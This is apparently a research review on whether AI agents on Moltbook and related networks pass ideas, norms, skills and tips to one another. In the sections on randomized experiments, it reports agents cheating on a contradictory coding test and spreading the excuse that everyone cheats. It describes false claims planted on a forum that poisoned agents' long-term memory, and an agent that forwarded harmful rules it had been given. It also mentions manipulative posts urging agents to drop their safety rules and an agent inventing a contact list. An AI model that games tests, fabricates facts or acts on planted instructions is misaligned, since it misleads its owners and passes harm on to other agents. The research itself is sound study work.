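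Li, Li and Zhou first looked at the site as a whole. The average of each day's posts settled within days and then hardly moved, but an average over tens of thousands of varied posts would be steady even if no agent had read another's. A more informative measure, each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours from the same day, rose for about three days and then stayed level, so the posts did not keep getting more alike. Agents also kept taking up new words and dropping old ones.

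For individual agents, they ran three tests.

The first compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, for agents with at least ten posts. Most agents changed modestly, and the most active changed least. The changes had no common direction, and agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

The second looked at votes. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into successive blocks of, for example, ten. Within a block, they took the 30% of posts with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest, and asked whether the next block moved towards the first group and away from the second:

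NP = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here d is the distance in meaning between two sets of posts, and NP is net progress. A positive NP means the agent shifted towards whatever had earned it votes. The NP values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

In the third test, Li, Li and Zhou measured whether an agent's next 20 or so posts after each comment on someone else's post resembled that post more than its previous 20 had. On average they didn't. The result was about the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent hadn't commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

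The shuffled votes and random posts are good controls, and they make these the most careful tests of influence on Moltbook so far. But the tests measure only changes in what an agent posts about, so they would miss an agent that learned a better way to back up its files and went on posting about philosophy. An effect that lasted a day could also disappear in an average over 20 posts. An agent needs about 40 posts to be fully included in the third test, which takes nearly a week at one post every four hours. That test therefore favours the heaviest posters, many of which may have been scripts.

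Li, Li and Zhou also looked for leaders. They ranked agents each day with PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents comment on it. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking members to name influential agents or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received references to accounts or posts that existed. They conclude that Moltbook lacked a shared social memory, which is plausible for a site less than a month old.

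### Did upvotes change what agents posted?

In *MoltNet*, Feng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about votes. They base their claim that agents "respond strongly to social rewards" on two measurements.

The first is the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. Among agents with more than 5 karma, this share was about 60% for those with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with less. Feng and colleagues interpret a share above half as a sign that the upvotes led the agent to post more.

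A simpler explanation is that Moltbook had by far its largest audience around the launch, so early posts had more potential voters, whether or not agents cared about votes. If an agent's best post were equally likely to be any of its posts, slightly under half of its posts would come after the best one on average. A share of 60% therefore means that popular agents tended to publish their best post early. By Feng and colleagues' standard, the agents with a share of 35% became less active after their best post.

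The second measurement compares an agent's posts with the description of itself in its profile. After an agent's most upvoted post, average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of the 9,214 agents tested. Feng and colleagues conclude that approval draws agents away from their stated identity. But they also found that similarity fell over an agent's first week regardless of votes, from 0.509 to 0.476 on a measure that includes comments. New agents often start with introductions that resemble their profiles and then move on to other subjects. To show that votes had an effect, Feng and colleagues would need to compare agents whose posts did well with similar agents whose posts didn't, and they describe no such comparison.

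The cryptocurrency posts make both results harder to interpret. On 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data ended, agents published 356,389 posts in mbc-20, a standard format for creating tokens. These were 96% of that day's posts, and mbc-20 posts make up 57.2% of the whole MoltNet dataset. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and then spent the rest of the month creating tokens would appear both to post more after a reward and to abandon its personality. Feng and colleagues don't describe removing these posts from either measurement.

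### Objecting to spam and risky advice

The token posts also produced some of the clearest evidence of norms on a live network. Feng and colleagues found token posts in 47 of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. They then collected 886 ordinary-language posts in which agents in these communities discussed the tokens. About a third (305) were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

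Of the 30 affected communities that discussed the tokens, 21 produced at least one complaint. Another 60 communities discussed the tokens without having received any, and 30 of them also produced complaints. Agents in those 30 were objecting to how others behaved elsewhere on the site, which suggests that they were applying a general rule about what members ought to do, and this is closer to a norm than anything in the naming games.

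It is less clear that the agents formed this norm together. Dislike of spam is common in the forum discussions that language models learn from, so the agents could have learned it in training. Feng and colleagues also don't report whether any agent stopped posting tokens after a complaint. Anagnou and Salge advise measuring what happens after a rebuke, which matters here because a script that posts tokens won't read the replies. The complaints are also few compared with the nearly 600,000 token posts on the site.

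Feng and colleagues' broader claim about norms needs more caution. They grouped posts with similar content in 189 communities and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one group that did in 130 communities. But it was given only the ten most typical posts from each group, so it recognized a shared format, which may be only a convention.

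Manik and Wang studied a rule that matters more for safety. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, posts that gave agents something to do were more likely than others to attract replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Manik and Wang counted language urging some action in 18.4% of posts, as Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*. Other agents gave the warnings without a moderator's help, and they gave them on the kind of post most likely to cause harm.

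AI companies also train assistants to warn people about risky instructions. An agent might post the same warning on an empty site, and the warning would then be a habit from training, like the equal payments in Huynh and colleagues' game. It would be a norm of the network if agents warned or obeyed more because other agents were watching.

Zhang and colleagues examined replies to posts that tried to manipulate agents, for example by urging them to break free of their safety rules. Only 7.5% of replies were warnings or reports, while 4.9% went along with the post and 17.0% discussed it as an interesting philosophical position. On average, the manipulative posts scored six times as high as ordinary ones, although someone may have inflated the scores.

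### Does hostility spread?

According to Feng and colleagues, conflict spreads among agents. When the opening post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. But most hostile comments received no reply, and agents' comments were much less hostile overall than people's comments on Reddit.

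In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) studied a broader category, negative sentiment, in 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments up to early May. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones. But only 29.7% of replies to negative posts and comments were negative themselves, while 53.4% were neutral. They conclude that agents mostly neutralize negativity.

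These results are compatible. In Ben chaabane and colleagues' data, 19.6% of all comments were negative, and replies to something negative were about one and a half times as likely to be negative as comments overall. Hostility raises the chance of more hostility, but the usual response is still calm.

Neither study shows that an agent stayed hostile afterwards. When a reply matches the tone of its thread, that is an effect of the context window, and it could end when the agent leaves the thread. Ben chaabane and colleagues found that the mood of one day's posts predicted the next day's comments no better than comments on the same day. They take this to mean that agents respond to what is in front of them and carry little over. The subject of a post may also matter, because a post that attacks an agent over a scam will attract angry replies about the scam, even from agents that ignore its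 tone.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data end in 2026 | What could change | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | Vocabulary of the site, pattern of replies | Earlier days, and human networks |
| Li, Li and Zhou | 8 February | Content of an agent's own later posts | Shuffled votes and randomly chosen posts |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | Number of posts, match with profile, complaints, hostile replies | For votes, the agent's own earlier posts; for hostility, other threads |
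| Ben chaabane and colleagues | 6 May | Sentiment of replies | Replies to neutral and positive messages |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. If an agent answers an angry post angrily, complains about spam, and then returns to its usual subjects for its next 20 posts, Feng and colleagues would be right to count the first two actions as social behaviour, and Li, Li and Zhou would be right to find no influence. Agents on Moltbook clearly respond to one another within a thread, but the studies with the best controls found little sign that they are different afterwards.

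The two teams do contradict each other on votes, and Li, Li and Zhou have the stronger case because they checked what would happen if votes had no effect. But their result applies to the first two weeks, and agents may have become more responsive since.

Lasting change would also be hard to detect because few members stayed long. Ning Li found that 75% of the agents that looked autonomous in the first period did not post in the second. In the MoltNet data, agents wrote an average of seven posts over the month.

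Memory could also explain the inertia, but none of these studies can test this. The public record doesn't show which agents saved notes about what they read, which carried a session over from visit to visit, or which started afresh. If most agents saved nothing, Li, Li and Zhou's results would reflect OpenClaw's settings in February 2026 more than how agents with good memories would behave. Later changes to OpenClaw may have increased the inertia, since its background process no longer adds notes from scheduled visits to the long-term file.

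### What observation can't establish

Two agents may start using the same phrase within a day of each other because they have the same owner or have read the same instructions, even if they run on different models and neither copied the other. Moltbook's skill file is an example of such shared instructions. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts contained "my human" talk, which an observer who had never seen the file could easily have taken for slang that spread from agent to agent.

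The record also doesn't show everything an agent read. An agent that commented on one post may have read 50 others without commenting. This is a problem even for Li, Li and Zhou's third test, because some of the random posts they used as a baseline could also have influenced the agent. A small effect of reading would then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

Observers can better judge whether agents influence one another when the record shows what the agents could see. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that used a public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. The agents remembered nothing between runs and could find material only on the page they were editing or in the list of recent edits. When the page favoured one way of writing something and the recent edits favoured another,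 new arrivals followed the page 72% of the time. A shared model does not easily explain this, because the agents would then have the same preferences on every page. However, the researchers do not know which of the available material the agents read.

The wiki also shows that a human-looking pattern, such as attention concentrated on a few posts, is not evidence of a social hierarchy. On Moltbook, as on Reddit, a few posts attract a huge share of the comments, and on the wiki a few pages attracted most of the agents. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia reproduced the wiki's pattern with a model in which each newcomer either starts a page or picks a line at random from the recent edits. The model does not include friendships, leaders or opinions about quality.

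Brach and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on Moltbook posts to see what would happen if the site's text reached the next generation of models. The model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. As a control, they trained the same model on an equal amount of text from Reddit, and its score fell to 21.4%. Most of the damage therefore apparently came from training on forum posts of any kind, rather than from agents passing bad habits to their successors.

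A similar control is possible on a live site. Wilson and colleagues have shown that researchers can run agents on Moltbook with files that are identical except for one setting. An experiment could instead vary what the agents read. One group would see the ordinary feed, while a program would remove a particular tip or complaint from the other group's feed. If the groups later behaved differently, in their owners' work as well as on the site, that post must have caused the difference. Repeating the experiment with memory switched off would show whether the effect depended on what the agents had written down.

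## Whether tips, phrases and topics spread on agent networks

Li, Li and Zhou found that agents on Moltbook kept writing about much the same things, whatever they read or earned votes for. Their averages could still miss a single phrase or trick passing between agents. Other researchers have therefore tracked specific items that might spread, including stock phrases, community jargon, tutorials and skill files.

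### Phrases that recur

In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched three weeks of Moltbook records, covering 90,704 active agents, for cascades, which they define as sets of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words. They treat the earliest post as the source and count any agent that later uses the phrase as having adopted it.

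The researchers found 10,323 cascades and classed 10,000 as memes or other text, 317 as skills and 6 as behaviour. They labelled each cascade by the community where its earliest post appeared, so a "skill" cascade is a phrase that first appeared in a community about skills, whether or not it taught anyone anything.

A few cascades were huge. Of those larger than 104, about one in 37 was at least ten times that size. Phrase counts in any large body of text are similarly lopsided, so this pattern isn't evidence of copying.

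Yee and Koh then used two statistical models to ask how repeated exposure affects adoption. One is a logistic regression, which gives the chance p that an agent adopts a phrase after k exposures:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −4.88 + 0.328k − 0.0074k²

If k is a plain count, p is 0.8% with no exposure, 3.2% after five exposures and 8.8% after ten. It peaks at about 22% after 22 exposures and then falls. Until about the thirteenth exposure, each one raises the probability by more than the one before, so the curve over that range looks more like the complex contagion that Yee and Koh say it rules out. They call the pattern saturation, meaning that each exposure adds less than the one before, but over that range this is true only of the left side of the equation.

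Their other model, a Cox model, estimates how quickly agents that haven't yet used a phrase start to use it. In a sample of 100 cascades, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower adoption rate. After five exposures, the rate would be 4% of its starting value, while in the logistic regression the chance of adoption rises fourfold. Yee and Koh cite both results as signs of saturation, but the effects are in opposite directions.

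Both patterns could also arise if no agent influenced another. A busy agent reads and writes more, so it is more likely both to see a phrase and to use it, which would produce the rising curve. Agents inclined to use a phrase tend to do so early, so most of those that have seen it many times without using it never will, which would produce the falling rate.

The method can also miss real transmission. Yee and Koh acknowledge that it doesn't detect an idea that an agent puts into its own words. Agents in transmission chains usually reworded ideas in this way.

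### The same words without contact

Shared instructions can produce matching phrases too. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes a version of Moltbook's setup in which each agent's program fetches a file from the site's server every 30 minutes and follows it step by step. OpenClaw also supplies template files. One includes the line "Each session you wake up fresh", according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If thousands of agents post about waking up fresh, each may be paraphrasing its own files.

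Suppose Moltbook adds a new phrase to its shared skill file at noon. Agents wake at different times, so one uses the phrase at 12:05, a dozen more use it by one o'clock, and new agents use it when they join the following week. The public record would show one early post followed by a growing number of others, just as it would if the phrase had spread from agent to agent. The phrase "my human" came from the skill file, but it would count as a cascade by Yee and Koh's definition.

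A shared model can have the same effect, since owners upgrade to a new version on different days. Yee and Koh couldn't check for this because the archive doesn't record which model each agent runs on.

Dube and colleagues argue that the agents' setup explains most of what looks like learning on Moltbook. They examined everything OpenClaw puts into the context window of one representative agent. Instructions, tool descriptions and the agent's own files came to about 25,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and a typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. They conclude that apparent peer learning may be better understood as a short-lived response to whatever is in the window.

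The 0.8% is a poor measure of influence, since a single line at the end of a long prompt can determine the whole answer. Their argument about memory is better. In the version of OpenClaw they inspected, what an agent read on the feed went into its memory files only if the agent itself wrote it there. They infer that an agent starts fresh on every visit to Moltbook. But this can't be true of all agents, since some, like Wilson and colleagues', keep one session going across visits.

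### Why communities sound different

Communities on Moltbook develop their own vocabularies. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 377,018 posts in 42 communities over 18 weeks. The average difference in vocabulary between two communities rose from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 means identical vocabularies. One community about agent infrastructure moved from general technical terms to regulatory jargon.

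Posts also became more alike within 23 of the 42 communities, significantly so in 12, and became significantly less alike within eight others. Small, specialized communities converged fastest. Part of the convergence may be due to communities narrowing their subject matter. When the researchers compared only posts on the same topic within a community, 103 of 170 comparisons still showed convergence, but only 27 were significant.

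A community can become more uniform even if none of its members changes. If six of ten agents write in technical jargon, and the other four leave and are replaced by jargon users, all ten will write in jargon. The researchers wanted to know whether Moltbook's communities had changed through this kind of selection or because members influenced one another.

If members adapt to a community, those that stay longest should adapt most. Li and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements using only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. Of the 31 communities with enough such agents, most showed no convergence. The long-staying agents did not converge significantly in any of the communities that had converged overall.

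Newcomers, however, fitted in from their first post. Its average similarity in meaning was 0.47 to the community the agent had joined and 0.34 to another community picked at random. Agents that fitted in better than the median also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks compared with 3.4) and posted more often (8.1 times a week compared with 6.8). Li and colleagues conclude that communities came to differ mainly because they attracted and kept suitable agents.

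The result for agents that stayed a long time is good evidence against gradual adaptation. The result for newcomers is weaker, because an agent that posts in a cybersecurity community will write about cybersecurity whatever its usual style. Li and colleagues tried to allow for this with the agents' profile descriptions, which explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted in. But a profile doesn't show what a particular post is about.

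An agent's first post also comes too late to be a baseline, because an agent usually reads the feed before it writes anything. If an agent picked up a community's vocabulary on its first visit and kept it, this analysis would make it look as though it had always written that way. The agent's earlier posts in other communities would be a fairer baseline. Even then, a good fit between the agent and the community could be due to the owner's prompt, since the owner may have chosen both the agent's subject and its style. The archive doesn't contain the prompts, so it can't be used to check this.

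Communities can also look alike because the same agents post in several of them, rather than because a style has spread. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same names. The Moltbook communities were harder to tell apart, and much of that similarity came from agents that posted in more than one. Of the Moltbook agents, 33.8% had posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues counted only agents that posted in a single community, Moltbook's communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's.

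### Posts that teach

Tips matter more than vocabulary for the claim that agents learn from one another. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, looked for tips in 28,683 non-spam posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. They counted a post as procedural (explaining how to do something) if its title contained a word such as "build", "tutorial" or "setup". By this measure, 1,755 posts (6.1%) were procedural.

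In a larger follow-up, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the share rose from 14.8% to 18.3% over three weeks. These figures are probably higher than the earlier study's in large part because the follow-up used a broader list of keywords, which included "how" and "built".

Many of these posts describe work an agent had done for its owner. One agent explained how it had built a skill that turned a family doctor's daily medical newsletter into a podcast for the commute. Another described a timer that woke it every 15 minutes to do the next job on a list and record the result. Agents also shared warnings. In a widely read post, one reported that a scan of 286 skills had found one disguised as a weather tool that stole its users' credentials.

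How-to posts averaged 181 comments in the smaller dataset, compared with 44 for posts about theory or philosophy. But the podcast post alone had about 74,000 comments, nearly a quarter of all those on how-to posts, so the average is a poor guide to how many a typical how-to post received. By the third week in the larger dataset, how-to posts averaged 2.2 comments. Agents also seldom asked for help. Statements outnumbered questions by about nine to one, so most tips went to agents that hadn't asked for them.

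To see how readers responded, two of the researchers classified 138 comments from five threads. They labelled 12% of them, about 17 comments, as "application". Their example is an agent that wrote, "Saving this to my local learnings". This is the strongest evidence in either study that a tip had an effect, but it is weak, because the researchers couldn't see whether the agent saved anything or later worked differently. Agents also invent experiences, as in the thread that nearly fooled Scott Alexander. Chen and colleagues say they cannot measure whether agents learn from their interactions, and neither study tracked whether a reader used a tip in later work.

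### The spread of skill files

Skill files give better evidence of copying than forum posts do, because two agents are much less likely to independently write the same long file than the same two-word phrase. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, found that another author had reproduced in full a 20,056-character skill that Anthropic published for handling Word documents.

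Researchers used software to compare the descriptions, instructions and code of 137,470 public skills. It identified 1.06 million pairs as clones, involving 66.8% of the skills, and 95.3% of these pairs had different authors. Grouping the clones left 56,043 distinct skills. But similar skills weren't necessarily copied, since two authors may ask the same model for the same kind of skill and get similar files. Exact duplicates are better evidence of copying, and they made up about 15% of the collection.

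Demand for skills also looks large. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills, grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June, with 62.3 million downloads in total. The top tenth of skills had 47% of the downloads. Even the less popular half averaged about 360 each, although 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment. Programs that copy the whole registry probably made some of those downloads. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention, not use. An installed skill may go unused if no task calls for it.

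It is also unclear how much of this copying agents do themselves. A person can publish, copy or install a skill without an agent recommending it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined about 138,000 skill files and found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 14.4%. The true share is probably higher, since many AI-written files carry no label. But a skill that an agent wrote at its owner's request didn't necessarily come from another agent. One contributor supplied 12.9% of the files, so bulk uploading accounts for part of the growth.

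Harmful skills spread through the same registries. Zhu and colleagues cite an incident in January 2026 that brought more than 1,200 malicious skills into OpenClaw's ecosystem. They also traced clones of 938 skills containing code that can be a security concern and found 6,376 related skills, 2,676 of which contained the same kind of code. Such code isn't proof of harm, because many legitimate skills need to run commands or use the network.

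ClawHub's three automatic scanners disagreed about 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two people reviewed a sample for Xiong and Zhang, who estimate that the best scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers thought needed a closer look.

Wide copying doesn't show that a skill is useful. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that marketplaces mainly rate software-engineering skills on safety, quality and readiness. ClawHub's checks don't directly test whether a skill still works in a different setting, which an agent would need to know before adopting another agent's method.

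### Choosing what agents read

Hiding a tip from some agents' feeds at random would separate influence from selection. To be a convincing test of transmission, the experiment would also need several other things:

1. The tip is one that agents rarely come up with alone, and it isn't in any shared file.
2. The agents later do ordinary work in a new session, after the original post has left their context windows.
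3. The researchers can read the agents' memory files and see whether the tip is there.
4. To show spread and not just influence, some agents that learned the tip pass it on to others.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) randomized what agents read in a coding experiment. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and a fourth member that followed a script. Each agent had to write a short program that passed five tests, but one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating. For example, one test required a program that identifies leap years to treat 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't.

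After all three agents had run their tests, the scripted member either said that it had cheated and that everyone did, said that it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or said nothing. Of the 420 agents in each condition, about 278 cheated after the dishonest message, 264 after silence and 234 after the honest message, so the honest example changed more agents' behaviour than the dishonest one. Ozer and colleagues found that peers influenced only models that had not already settled on one course of action, which helps explain why the overall changes are small.

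The excuse that cheating was normal spread more clearly than the cheating itself. When a teammate had said cheating was normal, 13.7% of the agents that cheated made the same claim, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Each team received its message at random, so a shared model, a shared prompt or selection can't explain the difference. But the agents read the message and acted on it within the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that they would remember it in the next one.

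*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full test. The researchers built an isolated copy of Moltbook, planted false claims in it and let OpenClaw agents browse it in the background. They then gave the agents tasks involving software security, finance or academic references. The claims misled agents in up to 61% of cases in the same session. Routine saving carried claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and the claims influenced up to 76% of tasks in a new session. Some claims still reached later sessions when the researchers mixed them with ordinary posts.

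This shows that what an agent reads on a forum can later affect its work for its owner, contrary to what Dube and colleagues inferred from OpenClaw's design. In the January 2026 version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent made background visits in the same session as its owner's conversations, so notes it saved from that session could include claims from the forum. OpenClaw's later rules for untrusted text were designed to make this harder. Zhang and colleagues planted falsehoods rather than useful tips, though a useful tip could presumably travel the same way. They didn't study whether an agent that read a claim told others.

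The agents were most easily misled when other agents appeared to agree with a claim, which fits the idea of complex contagion. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) gives less support for it. Agents that saw a feed of five posts by others came to use more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic. But when the researchers planted a one-sided argument, using four accounts had no reliable advantage over using one that reached readers equally often. Unlike in a thread full of agreement, the four accounts never appeared together, because each reader saw only one planted post per round.

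*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulated network that recorded who saw each message and how it reached them, so the researchers could separate a persuader's own posts from the same position relayed by other agents. Relayed messages were still linked to changes of opinion, though generally less strongly than the persuader's own posts. These are correlations, since the agents' own choices affected which messages they saw.

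No one appears to have published a randomized test of this kind on a live agent network. *AI-Gram* (2026), a study of a network where agents post pictures, includes a plan for one. Three agents would comment for a week on the posts of 20 randomly chosen agents but not on those of 20 similar ones, and the researchers would compare how much each group's pictures changed. The test is meant to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. By the usual calculation, that would take about 100 agents in each group, so a test with 20 would probably miss it. The test would also measure only what agents post, not whether they work differently for their owners.

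## Case reports of ideas and habits passing between agents

An average over thousands of agents can hide an idea that one agent took from another and kept. A case report traces such an idea from its source, and one sound case is enough to prove that agents can pass ideas on. Case reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the ideas that the same agents read and ignored, and people mostly write up episodes that surprised them.

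A case report is also only as reliable as its records, which are much more complete when researchers run the agents themselves than when the agents are on Moltbook.

### A borrowed idea and two religions

Eudaemon_0, one of the site's best-known agents, apparently took *ikhlas*, the Islamic idea of sincerity, from an agent called AI-Noon. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI-Noon had the job of reminding an Indonesian family to pray, which led it to answer other agents' posts in the manner of a Muslim jurist. When one agent claimed to have a sister, for instance, AI-Noon replied that Islamic law would probably recognize the relationship. Eudaemon_0 then wrote a post contrasting ikhlas with *riya*, or doing good for show, and applied both to agents. It also said it had learned more from AI-Noon in a private conversation.

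Because of that conversation, Scott Alexander suspects that a messaging app kept the idea in Eudaemon_0's prompt. Eudaemon_0's owner had apparently built the app.

Transmission is still the most likely explanation, but both agents' owners played a part. The subject came from a task one owner gave an agent, and the other owner's software probably kept it going. Alexander also suspected that the second owner was steering Eudaemon_0 to some extent, and no outsider has seen the prompt. One observer called the contrast "the first AI meme", which is generous because Alexander doesn't name a third agent that took it up.

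Two religions, Emergence and Crustafarianism, had dozens or even hundreds of adherents after three days, according to Astral Codex Ten. TokhyAgent, the agent that founded Emergence, left invitations under hundreds of posts. Crustafarianism, also called the Molt Church, named the first 64 agents to join as prophets, who could add verses to its scripture.

Much of the doctrine is weak evidence that the agents influenced each other. Chatbots produced similar talk of light and awakening with human users before Moltbook existed, so two agents that both preach awakening may simply share their training. But an agent that calls itself one of 64 prophets of a lobster church must have picked that up somewhere, most likely from the founder's posts. Even so, joining may have required only a comment, and Alexander reports no change in what members did elsewhere.

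The owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said the agent did so "while I slept". Alexander doubted this, and suspected either human guidance or a standing instruction to keep working on the religion. Both accounts could be true, because an agent can follow an instruction overnight that its owner gave in the evening.

An agent's own account of what it has learned or experienced is poor evidence, as the invented thank-you for a workflow showed, but it isn't always false. An agent called Emma described an experience from the previous year, and other agents doubted the story because OpenClaw was only weeks old. Emma then pointed to an eight-month-old Reddit comment in which its owner described the episode and named the assistant as Emma. Alexander couldn't work out how the agent knew about the episode, though its owner may have told it.

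### Why agents founded more than they continued

Three days after its launch, Moltbook was, in Alexander's words, "a graveyard of abandoned projects". He blamed the four-hour limit on what models such as Claude Opus 4.5 could manage alone, which is long enough to invent a religion and write its manifesto but not to make it last. A few agents planned a strike for 1 March, a month away, and had three likely participants. One agent had more success with a much smaller project. It offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done so and been paid.

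The models' limits are probably only part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is older and less capable than Opus 4.5, yet it kept projects going for months in the AI Village. According to AI Digest's summary *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, it wrote serial novels from July to October 2026 and then more than 4,400 poems for a single collection. (AI Digest, which runs the Village, has a language model write these summaries and warns that they may contain mistakes.) A Claude agent published the work, renamed poems with duplicate titles and caught contradictions in the plots.

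Gemini continued because its goal and notes were in the prompt at the start of every session. On Moltbook, agents were reminded of a new religion only if they had saved it, saw it again in the feed or had owners who kept bringing it up.

### Agents in a California community

In June 2026 hundreds of people stayed for up to four weeks at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary community in Healdsburg, California. Huxiu reported that 239 residents each brought an agent. But according to the organizers' account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organizers supplied the agents, each with its own memory, though residents could connect one they already used.

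The agents' main social task was to introduce people. A resident told an agent what they wanted, such as a business partner or a new home for a large dog, and matching software looked for someone suitable. The two agents then negotiated, and if both found a reason to continue, the suggested introduction could go to their owners. The software found 9,688 possible connections from 505 stated wishes. Residents saw 572 of these, and in 147 cases the two people began chatting. Of the 11,593 negotiation sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges. Successful negotiations took a median of 4.9 seconds, while the two people typically took 20 hours to both say yes. The organizers don't yet know how many of the introductions led to anything.

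A trip to the coast is a better example of an idea spreading. One resident told their agent they would love to organize one, and the agent mentioned it to other residents' agents in one-to-one chats. Someone else heard of the plan from their own agent, then set up a group and announced it in the community's main chat. The organizers don't reproduce the messages, and a trip to the sea is a common idea. If the account is right, the idea passed through at least two agents, but one person started it and another made it happen.

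A resident also built a public forum for the agents, who wrote 469 posts there and worked on a constitution. Huxiu describes the drafting as spontaneous, but the forum's builder may have suggested it. Neither account reports whether any agent followed the constitution.

Huxiu adds two incidents that the organizers leave out. On 13 June, agents named FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03 posted one after the other in a discussion, and the records showed that both replies came from one account. A reader going by the names would have counted two independent participants. Five days later, an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging the forum's discussions and distributing them for profit. Other agents objected, at least one refused to take part for money, and the argument went on for several rounds. This looks like a dispute about a norm, but the agents may have been expressing their owners' views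 or attitudes from their training.

Some agents invented facts about the people they represented. After receiving a personal summary, one early user said, "I don't know where it got that info from." An error like this could spread further than a wrong dinner time, because an agent uses its information about its owner when it negotiates with other agents.

Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would form norms within the first week, such as how to introduce themselves and give credit, and that these norms would vary across the community. The organizers' later account gives no measurements that would test these predictions.

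### Skills and rules in *Agents of Chaos*

Researchers can follow a skill more closely when they run both agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents lasting memory, email accounts and access to group chats. For two weeks, twenty researchers made requests of the agents and tried to mislead them. People initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents rarely set themselves tasks, even when their owners told them to act autonomously.

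One agent, Doug, had learned to download research papers with some human help. The researchers prompted it to teach Mira, which ran on the same model but on a differently equipped machine. Doug's first instructions failed because the website blocked Mira's request and Mira had no browser to get around the block. Mira reported what had gone wrong, Doug listed other ways to get the paper, and one of them worked.

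Alexander had wondered why one copy of a model would know a trick that another doesn't. In this case, Doug had already solved the problem on its own machine. The failed first attempt shows that an exact copy of a tip may not work for an agent with different equipment. The report doesn't compare Mira with an agent that had no help, so Mira might have found the solution alone. It also doesn't follow Mira to a later task.

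The same two agents also cooperated without being prompted. One noticed that the other had complied with a researcher's suspicious request and warned it, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

Harmful rules can spread in much the same way. A researcher who did not own an agent called Ash persuaded it to adopt a shared rule document, then later added harmful rules to the document. Ash acted on them and, without being told to, sent the document to another agent and explained it. Shapira and colleagues don't report that the second agent obeyed the rules, so the case shows only that the document spread. In a separate test, an agent refused every attempt to make it broadcast malicious instructions to others.

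The researchers were looking for failures and did not record every attempt that found none, so no one can calculate a failure rate from their cases.

### Errors and habits in the AI Village

The AI Village has a much longer record, with agents running on weekdays since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents usually get a new goal each week but keep their memories. After announcing a goal, the Village's team typically sends one to four more messages that week. Human viewers could also write in the group chat until the summer of 2025.

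In one of the worst errors from that early period, OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a contact list of 93 people while the agents were planning a public event. The list did not exist. As Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, every agent came to believe in it, and the group wasted more than eight hours. The agents are unlikely to have each invented the same list independently. When o3 couldn't find real data, it often made up placeholders and later treated them as real.

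An agent can also misread a true message. According to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Claude Opus 4.5 told the group at 10:29 one morning about a reader's question on Opus's blog. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that the question was on its own blog and went to answer it. Sonnet found no such comment and had told the group so by 10:54.

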